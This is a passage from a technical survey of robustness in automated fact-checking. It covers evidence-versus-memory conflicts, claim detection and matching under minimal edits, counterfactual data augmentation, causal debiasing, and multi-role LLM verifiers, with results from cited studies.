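The truth reading follows human fact-checkers, who judge a document against what they already know and so reject a trial in which heroin is a treatment for infants. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) turns this into a standard called situated faithfulness, which requires a correct answer whether the supplied text is right or wrong. The paper averages a model's accuracy with true texts and with false ones, as Sun and colleagues do for their stability method. The best possible score depends on what the model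 can answer from memory, since a false text gives no help. A model that is right 64% of the time from memory can reach at most 100% with true texts and 64% with false ones, an average of 82%.

When a text contradicts a model's memory, the model has no independent way to tell which is wrong. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) notes that models may persist with a confident wrong answer despite correct evidence, or accept fluent evidence that is false. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Memory is also least reliable for facts that change, but *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text is least likely to change a model's answer about these facts.

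How often the two readings diverge in practice depends on the quality of the evidence. Let *r* be the share of claims for which the evidence points to the right verdict, and *m* the share for which memory does. With two labels and independent errors, the probability that the evidence is right when the two disagree is

*r*(1 − *m*) / [*r*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *r*)]

When the evidence and the model disagree, the evidence is more likely to be right if *r*, the share of evidence that is sound, is greater than *m*, the share of the model's prior verdicts that are right. In PAVE, GPT-4o mini's prior verdicts were right 64% of the time. If 95% of the evidence were sound, it would be right in about 92% of its disagreements with the model, so even someone who cares only about truth should want the model to follow it. For Qwen3, whose prior verdicts were right 88% of the time, the evidence would be right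 in 73% of disagreements. If only half of the evidence were sound, as in the comparison of stability methods, both models' prior verdicts would be right more often than the evidence when the two disagreed.

The calculation's weak assumption is that errors in the model and errors in the evidence are independent. A planted page may target the claims that people get wrong, and a model may have learned a popular error from the same websites that the search returns. The calculation also treats all conflicts alike, but a trial of mustard gas as a treatment should raise more doubt than an unexpected population figure.

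**Reporting the conflict.** As a third option, the verifier can return the verdict that the evidence supports, with a warning that the evidence contradicts well-established knowledge. Readers can still check the verdict against the text. For the altered table, the verifier would return REFUTES and note that other sources give Mont Blanc a greater height.

Existing systems offer only part of this. The verifier in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* must return "conflicting evidence" when it judges that passages point in opposite directions, but it may not use that verdict when a single false passage conflicts with the model's memory. A task in the FaithEval benchmark, described in *Thomson* (2026), also covers only conflicts between documents, which the model must point out instead of picking a side.

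Under the assumptions above, GPT-4o mini would disagree with the evidence, and so warn, on about 38% of claims. Of those warnings, 92% would concern sound evidence, and readers would soon learn to ignore them. Qwen3 would warn about 16% of claims, and 73% of those warnings would be mistaken. A useful system would have to warn only about grossly implausible evidence, or look for a second source before warning. MedCounterFact suggests that a prompt is not enough to make the models it tested, all from 2025 or earlier, warn even about gross implausibility.

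A test can tell the model whether to judge what the text supports or what is true, rather than assume that one of these is the right task. *Task Matters* (2025) does this outside fact-checking, with items whose correct answer depends on whether the task calls for the supplied text or the model's own knowledge. PAVE asked for a verdict based on both and did not tell the models which should prevail. If each PAVE claim were tested once with each instruction, a verifier that had followed false evidence because it understood the task that way would give different verdicts, while one that could not distinguish the two tasks would give the same verdict twice.

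## Edits before the verdict: claim detection and claim matching

A fact-checking system can perform two steps before a verifier reads any evidence. Claim detection determines whether a sentence contains something to check. Claim matching searches existing fact-checks for one that already covers the claim, so nobody has to check it again.

The right response to an edit depends on the stage of fact-checking. The table uses the earlier claim that the Marlen Bridge opened in 1932 and covers the case where a fact-check of the opening year already exists.

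| Edited claim | Anything to check? | Does the old fact-check still apply? | Correct verdict on the original evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Marlen Bridge opened in 1937. | Yes | Yes | REFUTES |
| The Marlen Bridge did not open in 1932. | Yes | Yes | REFUTES |
| The Corran Bridge opened in 1932. | Yes | No | NOT ENOUGH INFO |
| The Marlen Bridge should have opened in 1932. | No | No | None |

Most detectors receive only the sentence, sometimes with its context. *RAVE* (2025) describes an exception that first retrieves evidence, then considers its relevance and the credibility of its source. Even without evidence, an edit can test whether a detector responds to what the sentence asserts or to something incidental, such as a name. The decision should depend on whether the sentence "makes an assertion about the world that is checkable", a definition quoted in *Machine Understanding of Scientific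 Language*.

One governor's speech contains the sentence "I promised that our roads would be the envy of the nation". Annotators labelled it a factual claim, presumably because a record could show whether the governor made the promise. If an edit shortens it to "Our roads will be the envy of the nation", only a vague prediction remains, and the label should change. If the edit replaces "roads" with "schools", the promise is just as checkable, and the label should stay the same.

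### Checkable and worth checking

The correct decision is less clear when the detector also has to judge importance. In *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, Majer and Šnajder (2024) call a claim factual if it concerns purported facts, and check-worthy if it also matters to society. People agree less about importance. In the datasets used in the paper, agreement between annotators was 0.69 for verifiable claims in governors' speeches but about 0.4 for check-worthy claims in COVID-19 news, although the figures come from different measures.

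Changing a name in a claim can legitimately change whether the claim is worth checking. Hyben, Kula and colleagues (2026), in *MultiCW*, count a claim as check-worthy if, among other reasons, it comes from a public figure or institution with wide influence. One of their examples is "The President announced new sanctions". If "The President" becomes "The chess club", the sentence is still checkable but matters much less. Their criteria also exclude common knowledge, such as the Earth orbiting the Sun. Swapping the two names makes that claim false, so the reason for excluding it no longer applies.

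A tester therefore has to state the criterion, and the prompt's wording can change the results considerably. Majer and Šnajder gave GPT-4 Turbo either a one-line question or the annotators' guidelines with examples. On check-worthy claims from US presidential debates, the guidelines raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.805 to 0.927. On verifiable claims in governors' speeches, they lowered it from 0.844 to 0.563. Naming the speaker and party helped more than adding the surrounding sentences, so the speaker's identity helped predict the labels. Whether a detector should use the speaker's identity depends on the criterion.

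### Changing only the demographic group

*Benchmarking Claim Detection* (Rayapet Madhusudhan, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Texas at Arlington, tested whether check-worthiness decisions depend on the group a claim mentions. Its dataset, ClaimHack, adds transcripts up to the 2024 election to ClaimBuster, a dataset of sentences from US presidential debates. Rayapet Madhusudhan used QLoRA to train models from the Llama, Phi, Mistral and Qwen families to classify sentences as check-worthy or not.

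A separate test set, based on claims from PolitiFact, changes only the demographic terms. For example, an edit would turn "Most Catholic schools in the state closed last year" into "Most Muslim schools in the state closed last year". The thesis measures how much each model's predictions change. The trained models classified the debate sentences well, but their predictions still changed with the group named in the claim. Adding demographic variants of claims to the training data reduced this bias for most but not all protected groups, without lowering accuracy.

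Measuring the change in predictions is practical because nobody has to label the edited claims. But a detector could pass by giving every sentence the same answer, as with paraphrase tests. The accuracy scores rule out such a detector, but they don't show whether a trained model reacts to small edits that should change its decision. The training variants and the test use the same kind of substitution, so the improvement may not extend to other incidental details, such as the name of a company or a town.

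*Unequal Verdicts* (2026) makes a similar edit at the verdict stage. It adds neutral, male and female versions of the speaker's job title to political statements from the LIAR benchmark. The models judged the truth of statements inconsistently across the versions, and their judgements showed directional bias.

### New domains and writing styles

More research exists on whether detectors work on unfamiliar kinds of text, but a change of domain is not a counterfactual edit. Debate sentences and tweets differ in topic, length, vocabulary and the share that contain claims, and often in the rules annotators followed, so researchers cannot tell which difference caused a drop in accuracy.

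Bell (2025), in *Less Can be More*, compared small and large models on 12,997 sentences from speeches and fact-checks, using a fifth of them for testing. He then tested the same models on 911 tweets, 63.0% of which contained claims. The last column of the table is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Accuracy on speeches and fact-checks | Accuracy on tweets | Share of tweets called claims |
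|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained | 91.7% | 63.3% | 99% |
| ModernBERT, trained | 91.1% | 63.7% | 99% |
| RoBERTa, trained in earlier work | 83.1% | 63.3% | 92% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, untrained | 57.1% | 60.7% | 73% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained | 85.0% | 63.4% | 99% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted | 82.4% | 68.0% | 88% |

The three models Bell trained answered "claim" for nearly every tweet, so their accuracy was almost the same as if they had always given that answer. Bell says training made Llama worse on tweets, but Llama's accuracy and F1 both rose, because most tweets contain a claim and answering "claim" almost every time therefore scores well.

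The models may have learned to label tweets without claims as claims from their training data. About half of the claims in that data come from AVeriTeC, which contributed no sentences without claims. A model could label all the AVeriTeC sentences correctly by learning that any text unlike a political speech is a claim, but it would then label every tweet as a claim too. This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-3.5, which had no such training, still rejected only about 23% of the tweets without claims.

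MultiCW has a similar problem, although Hyben and colleagues balanced its 123,722 texts by label, language and writing style. The best trained model, mDeBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, got 97.2% of formal texts right and 87.5% of informal ones. The source datasets had no formal texts labelled as not check-worthy, so the researchers took that group from Wikipedia, while most of the formal check-worthy texts come from fact-checking articles. A model could separate the two groups by recognising an encyclopedia's style, without judging importance.

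Translation may be another cue in the informal texts. In 11 of the 16 languages, the informal texts labelled as not check-worthy are machine translations from English. In Portuguese, French and German, where the informal check-worthy texts are originals, the trained models got 96% to 98% right overall. In Arabic, where the source data had enough originals for both labels, they got only 80% to 81%. Hyben and colleagues attribute the variation to differences in how languages express claims, but a model that had learned to recognise translated text would produce the same pattern.

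On texts in four additional languages, accuracy fell from 92.3% to 86.6% for mDeBERTa and from 91.8% to 81.3% for XLM-R, a similar model. The topics stayed roughly the same, so this is mainly a test of new languages.

The best of 15 large language models, Nemotron-4 340B, got 79% of the main test set right with only a prompt. None of the 15 is current. They also could not learn cues specific to the dataset, so mDeBERTa's 13-point lead does not necessarily mean it judges claims better.

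### The missing test of claim detection

Few published studies use minimal edits to test claim detection in large language models. The demographic substitutions in the thesis should usually leave the decision unchanged. The literature lacks a set of contrastive pairs in which a small edit makes a checkable sentence uncheckable, or the reverse.

Such a set could also separate checkability from surface cues. Numbers are a likely cue, because many checkable claims contain them. "The governor cut the school budget by ten percent" and "The governor cut the school budget" are both checkable. "The governor deserves two out of ten for the school budget" contains a number but expresses an opinion. A detector that relied on numbers would get the last two wrong. Pair accuracy would expose a detector that called everything a claim. Demographic substitutions in the same sentences would show whether a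 detector also reacted to details it should ignore.

Bell asks whether a detector trained on speeches would work on tweets written like speeches. Testing the detector on tweets and on the same tweets rewritten in the style of speeches, with their content unchanged, would turn his comparison of domains into a counterfactual test of style.

### Finding the fact-check of an edited claim

Claim matching has a more thorough test. Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *When Claims Evolve*, made six kinds of edit that social media users make to claims:

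- changing the capitalisation, up to writing everything in capitals
- adding typos, abbreviations and slang
- negating the claim once or twice
- replacing one or all of the names
- having a language model rewrite the claim
- rewriting it in African American English, Nigerian Pidgin, Singlish or Jamaican Patois

None of the six edits, including negation, should change which fact-check matches the claim. For example, a fact-check of "Covid-19 is only as deadly as the seasonal flu" is also the right one for "Covid-19 is not as deadly as the seasonal flu". FactEval found that rewording a claim can change a verifier's verdict, but in claim matching the risk is that the system never finds the fact-check.

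GPT-4o wrote and filtered the edits. In a human check, every edit it accepted was valid, but it had rejected about 44% of the valid ones, so the test may leave out some of the more unusual edits.

The search first uses a sentence embedding model to convert each text into a list of numbers, and ranks the fact-checks by how close their numbers are to the claim's. A slower model, the reranker, then reorders the top 50. The score is mean average precision over the top 20 results. A claim with one matching fact-check scores 1 divided by that fact-check's rank, or 0 if the fact-check is not in the top 20.

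The table shows how many points, out of 100, the edited claims scored above or below the unedited ones. Each cell gives the difference before and after reranking. The dataset is CheckThat22, which pairs tweets with short statements of claims that fact-checkers have already investigated.

| Edit | DistilRoBERTa | MPNet | Sentence-T5 large | SFR-Embedding-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capitals | −35.4 → −25.5 | 0.0 → +0.1 | −9.9 → −4.8 | −0.6 → +0.2 |
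| Most typos | −13.9 → −9.2 | −8.4 → −4.7 | −5.4 → −2.0 | −0.5 → −1.1 |
| Single negation | +1.8 → −5.2 | +0.2 → −6.7 | −27.2 → −18.5 | −1.2 → −6.4 |
| All names replaced | −5.4 → −7.4 | −9.8 → −1.3 | −5.4 → −1.5 | −1.1 → +0.9 |
| Heaviest model rewrite | +5.3 → −1.0 | +1.8 → −1.7 | +1.7 → 0.0 | +0.7 → −0.7 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | −6.6 → −6.1 | −8.5 → −6.3 | −3.2 → −4.0 | −1.2 → −0.9 |

SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which is built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, lost little performance before reranking. The smaller models had particular weaknesses. DistilRoBERTa is case-sensitive, while MPNet ignores case and lost no performance when capitalization changed.

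Sentence-T5 probably does worse on negated claims because its training on textual entailment pushed contradictory sentences apart. A matching system has to keep a claim and its negation together, even though a verifier has to distinguish them. The reranker seems to have the same problem. After reranking, all 12 search models in the study lost between 3 and 19 points on singly negated claims from CheckThat22, including models that had lost almost nothing before reranking.

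One of the paper's measures overstates how much reranking offsets the effect of edits. Reranking raised MPNet's score by 25.4 points on claims with all names replaced, but it also raised the score on the unedited claims by about 17 points. The gap between edited and unedited claims therefore shrank by only 8.5 points, from 9.8 to 1.3.

On FactCheckTweet, which pairs tweets with full fact-checking articles, replacing all the names still lowered performance by 4 to 19 points after reranking. Magomere and colleagues suggest that changed names matter more when the text to match is long. Some of the edits may also have changed which fact-check is right, as when one of their examples turns "a Harvard study" into "an Oxford study". A fact-check that traces the claim to a Harvard paper would answer only part of the new version, and one about the Marlen Bridge would not help check a claim about the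 Corran Bridge.

Claim normalisation, in which GPT-4o rewrites each claim in a standard form before the search, works better than reranking on several of these edits. The table shows MPNet's scores on CheckThat22 without reranking.

| Edit | Unedited | Edited | Unedited, normalised | Edited, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 76 | 68 | 77 | 78 |
| Negation | 78 | 74 | 80 | 79 |
| Names replaced | 76 | 66 | 76 | 75 |
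| Nigerian Pidgin | 74 | 65 | 74 | 73 |

Normalisation closed nearly the whole gap for all four edits. This is surprising for replaced names, because GPT-4o can turn a nickname back into a name, but to turn "Oxford" back into "Harvard" it would need to have memorised the original claim. The recovery could therefore depend partly on how famous the claims are, and might be smaller for new ones.

Training MPNet on pairs of claims and fact-checks raised its scores but did not make it consistently less sensitive to edits. In the typo test, its score rose from 76 to 90 on unedited claims and from 68 to 77 on edited ones, so the gap grew from 8 points to 13. Adding normalisation brought both scores to 89.

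Magomere and colleagues also tried the methods on 721 unedited claims from a different source and period. MPNet scored 52.5 on these claims, 58.0 with normalisation, and 62.1 with normalisation and training. NV-Embed-v2, a much larger embedding model, scored 64.0 without either, but it is slower and needs more storage. Normalisation also adds computation, because the system has to call a large language model for every incoming claim.

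## Training verifiers on counterfactual pairs

Aarnes and Setty's training on changed numbers and Deng and colleagues' training on deleted evidence each target one kind of edit. Two more general methods target any surface cue in the claim. One adds edited pairs to the training data so the cue no longer predicts the label. The other estimates the verdict the model would give from the claim alone and subtracts it from the verdict it gives with evidence.

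VitaminC's training gains came from the first remedy, but people had to write its claims. Later methods generate the pairs automatically.

### Copying an edit from the claim to the evidence

*CrossAug* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2021) automates the construction of the four claim-evidence pairs used in the symmetric FEVER test. It starts from a supported claim, such as that *Little Miss Sunshine* was filmed over 30 days. A language model rewrites the claim to make it false, here by changing "over 30 days" to "less than 10 days". Software then searches the evidence for the replaced words and makes the same change there. Pairing each claim with each version of the evidence gives the original pair and three new ones. If the rewrite changed more than three words, the software leaves the evidence unchanged, because longer replacements often produced nonsense.

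The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent after training on FEVER with different additions, averaged over five runs. Fool Me Twice is a set of claims that crowd workers wrote in a game.

| Added to the FEVER training data | FEVER | Symmetric | Adversarial | Fool Me Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.2 | 58.8 | 49.7 | 40.8 |
| Paraphrased claims | 84.3 | 59.0 | 52.5 | 40.6 |
| Edited claims only | 85.7 | 61.0 | 52.0 | 43.1 |
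| Edited evidence only | 85.9 | 67.1 | 51.5 | 43.7 |
| Both (CrossAug) | 85.3 | 68.9 | 51.8 | 44.2 |

Adding paraphrases hardly changed the symmetric score, so the 10.1-point gain did not come from having more data. Edited evidence alone brought 8.3 of those points. It pairs the same claim with a new label, so the model cannot fit both the original and the edited example by using the claim's wording.

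The model may instead have learned to match words, which is enough to label all four pairs in CrossAug's grid, as in the Tim Roth grid. Gains on the other two tests were much smaller, at 2.1 points for the adversarial claims and 3.4 for Fool Me Twice.

### Claims that need several pieces of evidence

Copying an edit from the claim fails when the decisive facts are spread over several texts. One claim in HoVer, a dataset of claims that take several Wikipedia pages to verify, is that the Ford Fusion was introduced for model year 2006 and that the 1997 CART Rookie of the Year drives it in NASCAR races. One text gives the model year, another lists Patrick Carpentier as a driver of the car, and a third identifies him as the rookie. His name links the second and third texts but does not appear in the claim.

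Zhu, Si and colleagues (2023), in *Explain, Edit, Generate*, therefore start from the evidence. For a supported claim, the method has four steps:

1. An explanation model picks out the sentences and words in the evidence that decide the verdict.
2. Software edits the names, dates, places and numbers among those words. It replaces a date, place or number with another from the dataset, such as 2006 with 2008, and swaps people or organisations between texts. It makes the same change wherever a name or value occurs, so that the links between texts survive. A classifier then checks that the edited evidence refutes the original claim.
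3. A language model writes ten candidate claims that the edited evidence should support. Each must contain at least one of the decisive names or values from every text.
4. The classifier compares the candidates with the original evidence and discards those that it still labels SUPPORTS. Of the rest, the software keeps the one closest to the original claim in meaning and in the names it mentions.

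For a refuted claim, the method leaves the evidence unchanged and generates a claim that it supports.

Zhu and colleagues used the results to train RoBERTa on HoVer and tested it on nine datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average of the nine published scores in the last row. T5-base and T5-large are two sizes of the model that generated the new claims.

| Test set | HoVer alone | With CrossAug | With ChatGPT's edits | With T5-base | With T5-large |
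|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer | 82.6 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
| FEVER | 76.7 | 65.9 | 77.8 | 75.1 | 78.1 |
| FEVEROUS | 69.4 | 70.1 | 69.0 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| PolitiHop (politics) | 48.7 | 54.6 | 44.5 | 52.9 | 47.1 |
| SciFact (science) | 62.8 | 58.0 | 60.6 | 65.4 | 62.8 |
| HealthVer (health) | 55.0 | 49.2 | 51.8 | 55.4 | 55.8 |
| PubHealth (health) | 53.0 | 39.2 | 45.0 | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Fool Me Twice | 61.5 | 56.1 | 50.7 | 62.2 | 61.2 |
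| VitaminC | 67.1 | 61.7 | 68.1 | 66.5 | 67.7 |
| Average | 64.1 | 59.7 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 64.9 |

The method clearly beats CrossAug and ChatGPT's edits, but both made RoBERTa worse on average. Compared with training without added data, the gain is less than 1 point. Some of the larger gains come from very few claims. The PolitiHop percentages are consistent with a test set of 119 claims, which would make T5-base's 4-point gain a difference of five claims.

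Zhu and colleagues say that their data improves accuracy on Fool Me Twice and VitaminC, the two sets built from contrasting claims or evidence. With T5-base, accuracy rose on Fool Me Twice and fell on VitaminC, and the reverse happened with T5-large. All four changes were smaller than 1 point.

Editing the evidence before writing the claim helped. When the researchers skipped that step and had T5-base write refuted claims directly, the average fell to 62.2%, below the score with no added data. Pairing the original claims with the edited evidence was the most useful part of CrossAug, but adding such pairs here lowered the average by about half a point for both sizes of T5.

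The gains may be small partly because many of the new claims change several details at once. In one example, the original claim is that a 1994 British romantic comedy, in which Charlotte Coleman played Scarlett, featured the song "Love". The new claim is that Marmalade Atkins directed a 1948 comedy in which Reg Presley played Charlotte Coleman. A verifier can reject the new claim for several reasons, so it learns little about which detail matters.

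The published label-flip rate also makes the method look better than it is. A RoBERTa classifier trained on HoVer classified 94% of the new claims as having flipped the label, compared with 31% for CrossAug. But a classifier of the same kind had already filtered the new claims, and the rate before filtering was 84%.

Zhu and colleagues chose small trained models to write the claims partly because ChatGPT often produced irrelevant claims, or none, when the edited evidence conflicted with what it had learned in training. *Mining the Explainability and Generalization* (2024) uses a similar explain-and-edit procedure to build training data for a large language model.

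### Rewriting the evidence with a language model

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, used a newer model, GPT-5 mini, to rewrite premises from SNLI while keeping the hypotheses fixed. In fact-checking, this corresponds to rewriting the evidence while keeping the claim fixed.

The procedure first ranks word pairs in the hypotheses with a modified version of LMI:

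log(count(*w*, *l*)) · log( *p*(*l* | *w*) / *p*(*l*) )

Taking the logarithm of the count reduces the weight of common phrases. Ordinary LMI ranks "in the" first for contradiction, although only 42% of the phrase's occurrences have that label. The new formula ranks "nobody is" first, with a score of 8.26, because it always occurs with contradiction, while "in the" scores about 2.4.

GPT-5 mini then made a minimal change to the premises of examples that contained these phrases. In one, it moved two boys on a trampoline indoors, which made the hypothesis "The boys are outside" false. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had to approve each edit. The final training data contained 14,631 originals and the same number of edited versions.

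Román Jaimes compared two ways of further training an ELECTRA-Small classifier that had already been trained on SNLI. One used only the edited pairs, and the other mixed them with an equal number of ordinary SNLI examples, redrawn for each pass over the data. The test used 468 pairs.

| Further training | Ordinary SNLI | Items in edited pairs | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
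| Edited pairs only | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Edited pairs and ordinary examples | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Pair accuracy rose by 17.5 points, which cut the share of pairs with at least one error by nearly half. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data reduced the drop in accuracy on ordinary SNLI from 5.3 points to 1.0 without reducing the gain in pair accuracy.

Both before and after the mixed training, pair accuracy is almost exactly the minimum possible given the item scores (63.2% and 80.6%). The model therefore got exactly one member right in nearly every failed pair, although training made such failures rarer.

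The test favours the method because the same pipeline generated the training and test edits, and it targeted the most predictive phrases in both. Kaushik and colleagues' human-written revisions of SNLI premises would be a more independent test.

Two choices would also cause problems in fact-checking. No edit has neutral as its new label, so the training includes no case where removing a detail should change the verdict to NOT ENOUGH INFO. The judges had to assume that anything the new premise did not mention was absent from the scene. That may be reasonable for a photograph's caption, but evidence rarely describes everything relevant, as in FEVER's Shakira example.

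### Subtracting the claim-only verdict

The second remedy leaves the training data alone. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification*, train one model on claims with evidence and another on claims alone. Each returns a list of probabilities for the labels, and the final scores are the difference:

*O*<sub>final</sub> = *O*<sub>claim, evidence</sub> − *O*<sub>claim</sub>

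In causal terms, the first list reflects the total effect of the input, and the second reflects the direct effect of the claim. The difference between them estimates what the evidence adds.

In one example, the claim and the evidence each list the US states where the electric chair is optional. One list has Idaho where the other has Virginia, so the correct verdict is REFUTES.

| | SUPPORTS | REFUTES |
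|---|---|---|
| Claim and evidence | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Claim only | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Difference | −0.09 | +0.09 |

The model with evidence would have answered SUPPORTS. Subtraction reverses the verdict because the evidence made SUPPORTS less likely than it was from the claim alone.

Suppose there are only two labels, and let *s* be the probability of SUPPORTS with the evidence and *b* the probability without it. The differences are *s* − *b* for SUPPORTS and *b* − *s* for REFUTES, so the method's verdict is SUPPORTS if *s* > *b* and REFUTES if *s* < *b*. Each claim therefore has its own threshold, *b*, instead of the usual 0.5.

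This rule suits contrastive pairs that share a claim. Suppose the model gives SUPPORTS a probability of 0.99 with supporting evidence and 0.89 with refuting evidence. An ordinary verifier gets only the first right, but subtracting *b* = 0.98 gets both right. However, if supporting evidence gives *s* = 0.97, the rule changes a confident, correct verdict to REFUTES.

A milder version would subtract only a fraction α of the claim-only probabilities. The verdict would then be SUPPORTS if *s* − ½ > α(*b* − ½). Xu and colleagues mention such a coefficient, but they subtract the full amount in their printed formula and examples.

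They tested the method with BERT on three sets of FEVER claims. The "Hard" set contains pairs from the development set that a claim-only model gets wrong. All figures are percentages.

| Test | BERT | Best earlier method | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 72.1 | 78.9 | 84.7 |
| Hard | 78.1 | 82.3 | 90.2 |
| Adversarial | 61.9 | 67.2 | 68.3 |

In their survey of attacks, Liu and colleagues report the improvement over CrossAug and related methods as at least 5.85 points on unbiased claims. That matches the symmetric result, but the improvement on the adversarial claims was only 1.1 points, which is within the variation between training runs.

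The Hard test favours subtraction because it contains only pairs that the claim-only model got wrong. Subtracting that model's output pushes the verdict towards the right answer on these pairs, but away from it on pairs the model got right. Hard contains 3,317 of the 16,664 development pairs, so the claim-only model was right on about 80% of the full set. Xu and colleagues don't report accuracy on the full set, where subtraction could do more harm than good. They selected their tests on multi-text claims and on real claims from websites in the same way.

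Subtraction can also remove correct parametric knowledge, which is a drawback if the aim is to judge whether the claim is true. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that subtraction can remove useful information when a claim has no obvious cue, such as one about which islands Scandinavia includes.

### Newer causal methods

Later work extends the causal approach to claims that need several pieces of evidence. *Causal Walk* (2024) estimates the effect of the chain of reasoning that connects the evidence, and uses language models to build a symmetric version of the PolitiHop dataset. *MuPlon* (2025) represents the claim and the evidence as a graph, gives less weight to irrelevant parts, and uses counterfactual reasoning to remove bias from the rest.

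The most recent method is *Dual-Debias* (2026), which Yang, Song and colleagues published in *Neurocomputing* in September. It has two branches and adjusts its correction for bias with a constraint based on Jensen-Shannon divergence, the measure of disagreement that Sun and colleagues also used. An adjustable correction could do less harm than a fixed subtraction on claims without a strong cue.

Yang and colleagues tested it on PolitiHop in English and CHEF in Chinese, and on a symmetric version of each. They built the symmetric CHEF themselves. The abstract reports consistent improvements over existing methods across datasets and languages, but does not give their size. Including the ordinary versions improves on the 2023 paper because it can show whether the method performs worse on ordinary data.

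### Unseen edits and ordinary data

Gains from automatically generated pairs have not reliably carried over to other kinds of edit. CrossAug raised accuracy on the adversarial claims by 2.1 points in Lee and colleagues' experiment, but lowered it by 0.2 points in Xu and colleagues' comparison. When Zhu and colleagues applied CrossAug to HoVer, accuracy fell by 5.4 points on both Fool Me Twice and VitaminC. Training on edited claims also made Aarnes and Setty's model worse at detecting changed numbers in evidence.

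The best evidence of transfer is VitaminC's 10-point gain on adversarial claims. The variety of its revisions or the quality of its human-written claims could explain this gain, but so could its size. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train on equal numbers of pairs from each source and test on a kind of edit that none of them contains.

The loss of accuracy on ordinary data is smaller and easier to control. CrossAug lost 0.8 points on FEVER, and Román Jaimes kept the loss to 1 point by mixing in ordinary examples. Some loss is expected when a model stops using cues. Researchers could check whether this explains the drop by separately scoring the claims that a claim-only model gets right and those it gets wrong. Accuracy should fall on the first group if the model has only stopped using cues, and on both if it has become worse at reading evidence.

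### Larger models and several roles

These experiments trained small classifiers, so they provide little evidence about large language models used without fine-tuning. The first remedy requires training, but subtraction could work without it by prompting a model for label probabilities with and without the evidence. However, subtraction might mostly remove parametric knowledge. The stability method that Sun and colleagues tested with PAVE also compares answers with and without evidence, but it chooses one instead of subtracting.

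Developers can instead spend more computation on each claim. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* compares three ways to do this on 300 AVeriTeC claims. For each claim, every method received the same mix of evidence annotated for that claim and evidence written for other claims. Each claim could receive one of four verdicts, including one for conflicting evidence.

The first way is to use a larger model. The second is to ask the same model five times with the evidence in different orders and take the majority verdict. The third is a "Tribunal", in which two model roles propose quotations for or against the claim. Software checks that the quotations exist, and a third role, the auditor, judges what each one establishes without seeing which side it was meant to support. Fixed rules then turn the accepted findings into a verdict, or the Tribunal abstains.

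| Method | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, asked once | 186 | 3,754 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, asked once | 156 | 3,824 |
| Gemma 4 31B, asked once | 157 | 3,909 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, vote of five | 196 | 18,678 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, Tribunal alone | 164 | 17,244 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, Tribunal overrides when it decides | 195 | about 21,000 |

The larger Qwen model did worse because it answered "not enough information" more often. When it chose another verdict, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the smaller model. For example, one claim named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the jail sentence but didn't name the men, so the larger model answered "not enough information". The annotators had labelled the claim supported.

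That strictness follows the prompt, which asked for evidence of the whole claim. The researchers also developed the prompt with the 9-billion-parameter model, compressed all the models and switched off their reasoning. The result therefore does not show that larger models are generally worse verifiers.

Voting and the Tribunal each added about 3 points to the smaller model's accuracy but used roughly five times as many tokens. The Tribunal's result depended mainly on the auditor. When two versions of the Tribunal shared an auditor, they reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of claims, whichever models proposed the quotations. Using an auditor from another model family did not make its errors more independent of the original model's errors.

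The study did not use counterfactual edits, so it does not measure whether either method reduces reliance on cues. Voting seems unlikely to reduce it, because all five answers come from the same model. The single answer and the vote were both wrong on 94 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 81 of them.

The Tribunal can also treat shared wording as evidence. In a test without the annotated evidence, one claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. An unrelated item mentioned a prank website called React 365. Both proposing roles quoted the item against the claim, the 9-billion-parameter auditor accepted the quote, and the Tribunal returned "refuted". With the larger Qwen model as auditor, the Tribunal abstained.
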